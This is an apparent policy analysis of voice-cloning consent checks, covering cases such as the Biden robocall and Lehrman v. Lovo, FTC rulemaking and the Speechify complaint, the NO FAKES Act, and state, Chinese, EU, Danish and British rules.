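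A consent check would probably have stopped Carpenter from cloning Biden's voice, because he had only public audio of Biden and was doing a quick job for a small fee. He could have looked for a service without a check, and Kramer could have hired an impressionist, although an impressionist would not have served Kramer's stated purpose.

On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts robocalls. Callers who use them therefore generally need prior consent from the people they call. The ruling applies only to callers and does not require cloning services to get permission from the people whose voices they clone.

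The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for faking the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. His defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. The acquittal shows that punishment can be uncertain even when investigators know who made a clone, who paid for it and which service produced it, though it offers little evidence about cloning itself.

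### Harm to the people copied

Fraud statistics count the people deceived, but the person whose voice is cloned can also be harmed, sometimes without any money changing hands. Brookman mentions a Maryland high school athletic director who reportedly used cloning tools to imitate the school's principal. The fake recording contained racist remarks, and the principal received threats because of it. A consent check might well stop this sort of offender, an employee with a grudge and no technical background.

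The threat to voice actors is more commercial, and contracts have been their main protection so far. SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, went on strike against video game companies in July 2024. The agreement its members ratified a year later requires consent and disclosure when a company makes a digital replica of a performer, and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. These terms address how long consent lasts and what it covers, which a recorded consent script usually leaves open. But they bind only the companies that sign, and give no protection against a stranger who uploads an actor's showreel to a cloning service. The union also supports the federal NO FAKES Act.

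In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accuse the provider itself, Lovo, of obtaining their recordings through the freelance site Fiverr under false pretences. Lehrman says the buyer told him the audio was for academic research, and Sage says she was told it was for test radio scripts. They received $1,200 and $400 respectively. They allege that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names.

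In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the actors proceed with claims for breach of contract and under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws. He dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. The surviving claims rest on existing law and do not depend on a new duty to verify consent.

A check on Lovo's customers would not have helped either actor, because the customers didn't upload the recordings and had no reason to think that a voice in the company's own catalogue lacked permission. Speaker matching would not have helped them, since the actors had made the recordings themselves and the dispute is over what they agreed to. To cover cases like this, a consent law would need to apply to the provider's own voice library as well as to customers' uploads.

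### Whether open-weight models defeat the purpose

Fraudsters can avoid every provider's consent check by downloading an open-weight model, and Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice suggests that people do misuse open models. The objection that a legal duty would burden honest customers while criminals moved elsewhere holds only if most offenders would switch to these models.

The usual reply is that many offenders take whatever is cheapest and easiest. Winters argues that mainstream companies openly advertise scam tools, so fraudsters aren't limited to open-source software or the dark web. He is right about availability, and the tests of commercial services support him, but they don't show that fraudsters actually use Speechify.

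There is little direct evidence about which tools people use when they misuse voice cloning. The Biden robocall fits the argument that they use commercial services, since Carpenter used a cheap one. Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2024 that a Russian influence campaign had very likely used ElevenLabs for voice-overs, though the synthetic voices were not necessarily clones of real people. In early 2024, criminals used a video call with fake versions of a finance chief and other colleagues to steal $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup. Ferraro's account of that theft doesn't name a tool, but a group able to stage such a call could probably have run its own software.

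Cases traced to a specific voice-cloning tool may also overstate the share of fraud that involves commercial providers. ElevenLabs offers a tool that recognises its own audio, and detection companies have plenty of samples from popular services. Clips from an obscure or modified open model are harder to attribute.

The benefit of a consent check depends on the share of offenders who now use providers and the share of those who would give up if refused. Neither is known. If both were 50%, a check that never failed would prevent a quarter of the cloning. If 80% used providers but only 10% of those gave up, it would prevent 8%. Answers to Hassan's questions about violations could help estimate the first share. The second is harder to estimate, and it will probably fall as open-weight models become easier to use.

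Family-emergency scams are older than voice cloning, and Brookman notes that callers used to attempt a rough imitation of a young relative. Some fraudsters whom a cloning provider refused would go back to doing that. They would presumably fool fewer people, so a consent check could reduce losses even without reducing the number of calls.

### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

The FTC has also looked for defences that work regardless of which tool made the clone. In November 2023 it announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a public competition for ways to prevent, detect or evaluate harmful cloning. It named the winners in April 2024. Three teams shared $35,000, and Pindrop received a recognition award without prize money because it was a larger organisation.

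Two of the four entries detect synthetic speech. AI Detect, from David Przygoda and Carol Espy-Wilson, uses machine learning to distinguish real voices from generated ones. Pindrop's entry detects generated voices during a phone call, analysing the audio in two-second pieces. A warning in the first minute could have helped Schildhorn or Del Mastro, regardless of whether the clone was made with a provider's service or on someone's own computer. A detector would not catch a human mimic, though, and people would learn to ignore its warnings if false alarms were frequent.

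DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds small distortions to a recording that listeners barely notice but that cause cloning software to produce a poor likeness. An actor could apply it to a new showreel before posting it. It can't protect recordings already online, and distortions designed against current models may fail against later ones.

OriginStory, developed by Visar Berisha and colleagues at Arizona State University, uses sensors in the microphone to measure signals from the speaker's body during speech and marks the recording as human. This would also make a strong liveness test for a consent check, because a loudspeaker playing a cloned voice wouldn't produce those signals. However, it requires new hardware, and until most phones have the sensors, a grandparent couldn't tell from an unmarked call whether the voice was cloned.

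## Laws, bills and the positions taken on them

Few laws on cloned voices require anything of the provider before it makes a clone. Most apply to the person who uses the clone, the platform that hosts it, or the employer who wants rights over it. China regulates consent when a voice is cloned, but the provider only has to prompt the customer to obtain it. The strictest proposal, from a British campaign, would make developers prove they had consent.

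| What a provider would have to do | Measures |
|---|---|
| Prove consent | Save Our Voices (British campaign) |
| Prompt the customer to get consent | China's deep synthesis rules |
| Pay for harm afterwards | Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act (a US bill), both for some tools only; possibly the FTC Act |
| Remove content on notice | NO FAKES Act and Denmark's likeness amendment, mainly for platforms that host uploads |
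| Label output | EU AI Act; China's deep synthesis rules |
| Nothing specific to cloning | FTC impersonation rule; California and New York contract laws |

### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's impersonation rule, published in final form on 1 March 2024, bans posing as a government agency or a business. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), published the same day, proposed two additions. One would ban impersonating individuals. The other, the "means and instrumentalities" clause, would make a company liable for supplying goods or services if it knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use them for illegal impersonation. A provider that let anyone clone any voice might well have reason to know. The clause would also strengthen enforcement, because the FTC can seek civil penalties for breaking a rule but generally can't for a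 first violation of the FTC Act alone.

The technology industry mostly opposed the second addition. A Federal Register notice (2024) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association both supported the ban on impersonating individuals. But Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that the additions would create no compliance costs, and two other trade groups asked whether the clause would discourage useful products that fraudsters might misuse. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, argued that the FTC had not identified any supplier that had itself passed on a false statement. That is a fair objection to the legal theory, but it doesn't show that suppliers play no part in the harm.

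In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the clause "at this time", and gave no reason beyond further consideration. It held a hearing on the other addition, a ban on impersonating individuals, on 17 January 2025. That ban appears to be pending, since the FTC's agenda for 2026 still lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings.

The FTC's own documents suggest that no 2025 FTC rule requires providers to verify consent, although some vendors' websites describe one. By the start of 2025, the agency had shelved its clause on suppliers. Even that clause would have penalised companies for what they knew or should have known, without requiring them to verify anything.

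### Do weak safeguards already break the law?

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In its complaint against Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America argues that inadequate consent checks are both.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if the benefits don't outweigh it. The Federation's argument is strongest on the second part, since people whose voices are cloned may never have heard of Speechify. On the third, it says better checks are affordable and lists several, including live confirmation by the voice's owner. Its evidence on cost is thin. For identity verification, it cites a pricing guide from ComplyCube, which sells that service. A proper comparison would also count the honest customers a check turns away.

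A 2010 appeals court decision, *FTC v. Neovi*, helps the Federation. Neovi ran a website where customers could create cheques drawn on a bank account without adequate proof that they controlled it, and fraudsters used it heavily. The court held that Neovi's own conduct was unfair even though other people committed the frauds. A voice-cloning service that doesn't check whose voice it copies is in a similar position, although a clone of a stranger's voice sometimes has a lawful use, unlike a cheque drawn on a stranger's account.

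The deception claim requires a misleading statement or practice that would matter to a reasonable consumer. The Federation says Speechify's script only looks like a safeguard. That would matter little to a customer cloning her own voice, unless she worries that somebody else will clone it too. The Federation has a simpler example in Speechify's marketing. Customers must tick a box affirming that they aren't submitting a politician's voice, but the company's blog promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for uses including pranks. The Federation found no evidence that Obama had licensed his voice.

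The FTC is unlikely to welcome the unfairness claim. In December 2025 it set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency refused to condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* says the reversal covered both the unfairness theory and the theory that Rytr had supplied the means of deception. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the first FTC action under a White House instruction to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

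This reasoning applies less to the claim that Speechify misrepresented its own safeguards, because that claim concerns what the company told customers. State attorneys general also received the complaint, and they can enforce their states' consumer protection laws whatever the FTC decides.

### The dispute over Section 230

Speechify could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, also cited Section 230 in opposing the FTC's clause on suppliers.

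Providers can point out that the customer picks the voice, uploads the recording and types every word. The Federation replies that Speechify's software creates the audio, so the company isn't merely hosting it. In a family-emergency scam, the customer supplies the lie, but the model produces the resemblance to a grandchild that makes it believable. The Federation therefore has the better argument, at least for the cloned voice itself.

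The Federation's fallback arguments are weaker. It points out that Section 230 allows states to enforce laws "consistent with this section", but the same provision bars state claims that are inconsistent with it, so the Federation would still have to show that the state law is consistent. It also cites the exception for federal criminal law, which does not apply in a civil case. Congress could settle the matter by writing an exemption from Section 230 into a new statute, as the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act have tried to do.

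### What the NO FAKES Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The person copied could sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public. A record label could also sue over replicas of an artist it has under exclusive contract. Senator Chris Coons and 15 co-sponsors introduced the current version of the bill on 20 May 2026.

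The bill would also create liability for offering certain products and services. A product falls under this clause if it meets any one of three tests:

- it is "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual", or of several;
- it "has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than" producing such replicas;
- its seller markets it for that purpose.

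None of this requires a consent check. It probably doesn't cover ordinary cloning services either, because a tool that copies whatever voice the customer uploads, such as Speechify's offer to "clone anyone's voice in seconds", isn't designed around a "specifically identified individual". A "Barack Obama voice simulator" would fit that description, as would a downloadable model trained to sound like one singer.

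Several other provisions protect general-purpose tools. A provider outside the clause isn't liable for replicas its customers publish. A provider is liable for offering a covered product only if it has actual knowledge or wilfully avoids gaining it, and the bill disclaims any general duty on online services to look for replicas. Verifying consent would give a provider no extra protection, which is a missed opportunity if the aim is to encourage checks.

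The bill would also do little about phone scams, because it covers making a replica available to the public, and a call to one person is hard to describe that way. The committee's amendments moved the text further towards regulating use. The May version referred to an unauthorised replica, while the June version generally refers to a replica "the use of which was not authorized". Senator Marsha Blackburn, the lead Republican sponsor, defended the bill on the Senate floor as a tool against online scams, which fits fake celebrity advertisements much better than family-emergency calls.

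Its licensing rules deal more directly with consent. A living adult could license their voice for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A minor's license could last at most five years and would need court approval. Contracts under a suitable union agreement would be exempt. The short statements that OpenAI and Microsoft ask speakers to record would rarely describe the intended uses in enough detail to qualify.

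### The case for the bill and the case against

Supporters argue that people need a single nationwide right. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes current state laws as inconsistent and notes that copyright protects creative works but not a person's voice. Someone without fame or a recording contract may have little legal protection. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA published a letter supporting the bill with more than 16,000 signatures, and that YouTube and TikTok also support it. *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, from the record labels' trade body, the RIAA, says the bill would reduce costly litigation and let American AI companies compete. Technology firms have another good reason to back the bill, because its protection for general-purpose tools would benefit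 many of them more than the new right would burden them.

One free-speech objection to the bill concerns parody. The bill exempts news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, but parody must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and a platform would have to judge from a complaint whether a clip meets those conditions. Labelling the clip as fake would not be a defence. Supporters can fairly reply that the exemptions cover most of what satirists do, and that courts already apply similar tests in copyright cases.

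A consent check would restrict parody more than this bill would. Under the bill's exemption, a comedian could lawfully publish a clip of a cloned senator, but no senator would read the consent script for it. The comedian could still do an impression. If Congress required every provider to run a check, it would be restricting lawful speech before anyone made it, and the law would face a serious First Amendment challenge. An exception for parody would be hard to write, because a provider can't tell how a customer will use a voice when it is uploaded, and a fraudster can claim to be a comedian.

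Critics also expect platforms to remove too much. A platform could owe up to $750,000 per work if it made no good-faith effort to comply, but it would usually owe nothing for wrongly removing a joke. NetChoice, a technology industry group, calls this "a dangerous financial incentive", according to Roll Call. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that earlier drafts gave the person who posted the material no formal way to contest a removal. The 2026 version adds one, and anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000.

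The new procedure is still lopsided. The person who complains needs only an electronic signature, while the person who wants a clip restored must sign on paper in front of a notary, give their contact details and agree to a court's jurisdiction. The platform may still refuse to restore the clip, and if it does restore it, it must wait at least 14 days. A short political joke taken down in the week before an election would therefore stay down until after the vote.

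The bill would weaken anonymity in another way, because a person who claims that a clip copies them could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify whoever posted it. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first assessing the claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to this power in the 2025 version. Supporters can point out that copyright law has had a similar subpoena since 1998, and that it is hard to sue someone whose name you don't know. Requiring a judge to review the claim first would keep most of the subpoena's benefit and make it harder for a politician to unmask a critic.

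People who agree about fakes disagree about licensing. A right to license one's voice helps a star with a lawyer more than an unknown actor who needs the job, and may leave the actor's voice under a company's control for ten years. The limits on duration and the required description of uses reduce this risk, but a licence that meets these requirements can be valid and still have bad terms for the actor.

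The bill would not apply to most general-purpose open-weight models unless they were built or marketed to copy particular people. Mandatory consent checks would burden small developers much more, since they would need speaker matching, a liveness test and someone to handle failures. Large providers could afford the cost and might benefit from a rule that their smaller competitors struggle to meet.

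### Stalled in the Senate

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the No Fakes Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Manfredi (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, calls the vote unanimous, but four senators (Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt) raised concerns at the meeting, mostly about speech.

On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop, and Cruz objected. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-made videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

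The NO FAKES Act, if passed, would leave many existing state laws in place. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, describes the bill as overriding future state laws on digital replicas. The bill's text preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025, including claims against companies that offer replica-making tools. If a state later let people sue providers for skipping a consent check, federal law might block those suits, at least where the clone appeared in a song, film or other expressive work.

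### Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is the nearest state equivalent. It protects everyone's voice. Its tool-maker clause creates liability for offering software or a service whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The wording is arguably broader than the federal bill's, because it doesn't mention a "specifically identified" person.

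A provider sued under the ELVIS Act would answer that its primary purpose is lawful cloning. Good consent checks would help it prove that, and a tick box would help little, so the Act gives providers an indirect reason to verify consent. But providers have to guess how much checking is enough, and victims have to find out which service made the clone before suing. The Consumer Federation of America says Speechify's conduct violates the ELVIS Act and newer "digital forgery" laws in Pennsylvania and Washington.

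California and New York have concentrated on contracts. Since January 2025, both have refused to enforce certain terms that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise do in person. A term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. These laws help an actor whose contract contains a broad clause, but like SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement, they don't protect the actor from strangers who clone their voice. Both states also have older laws against the commercial use of a person's identity. Fenwick says these cover AI-generated uses, but they apply only after the use has happened.

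### China, Europe and Britain

China's deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023, apply to services that generate or alter media. Providers of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt customers to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. The provider doesn't have to contact the person or inspect any proof. This is close to self-attestation, but the rules also require providers to verify their customers' real identities, which makes a fraudster who lies about consent easier to trace. Providers must also label synthetic voices that might mislead the public.

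In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings a company had used to build a text-to-speech voice. The company had a licence for the recordings, but the court held that the licence did not include permission to clone her voice.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a machine-detectable form, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The disclosure duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work. Neither duty requires the consent of the person cloned.

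European data-protection law comes closer to a consent requirement. A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so anyone who clones a voice from it for business purposes needs a legal basis. Consent is one of six possible bases, and a company that relies on it must be able to demonstrate it. A provider may argue, however, that the customer is responsible for having a legal basis. The law also complicates consent checks because it gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, including the voiceprints used in speaker matching. A provider can ask the person reading the consent script to agree to the matching, but not the stranger whose recording a fraudster has uploaded. A law requiring consent checks would need to authorise the matching explicitly.

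Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend copyright law so that people could object when others publish realistic imitations of their voice or appearance. The draft was to take effect on 31 March 2026 and made exceptions for parody and satire. Like the NO FAKES Act, it is about publishing a replica, so it would mostly affect platforms and the people who post on them. It would not require cloning services to ask for permission.

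The British Save Our Voices campaign of August 2026 would make developers prove that they had consent. English law has no general right in a person's voice, and the usual substitute, a claim for "passing off", works mainly for people with a commercial reputation to protect. Putting the burden of proof on developers would help people without one. It would also be more flexible than a compulsory script, since a signed contract or an executor's letter could serve as proof for someone who has died or can't speak. And it could cover a provider's own catalogue of voices, which a check on customers' uploads would miss, as the Lovo case shows. But it is hard to decide what should count as proof. If a customer's signed statement were enough, developers could comply by continuing to use tick boxes.
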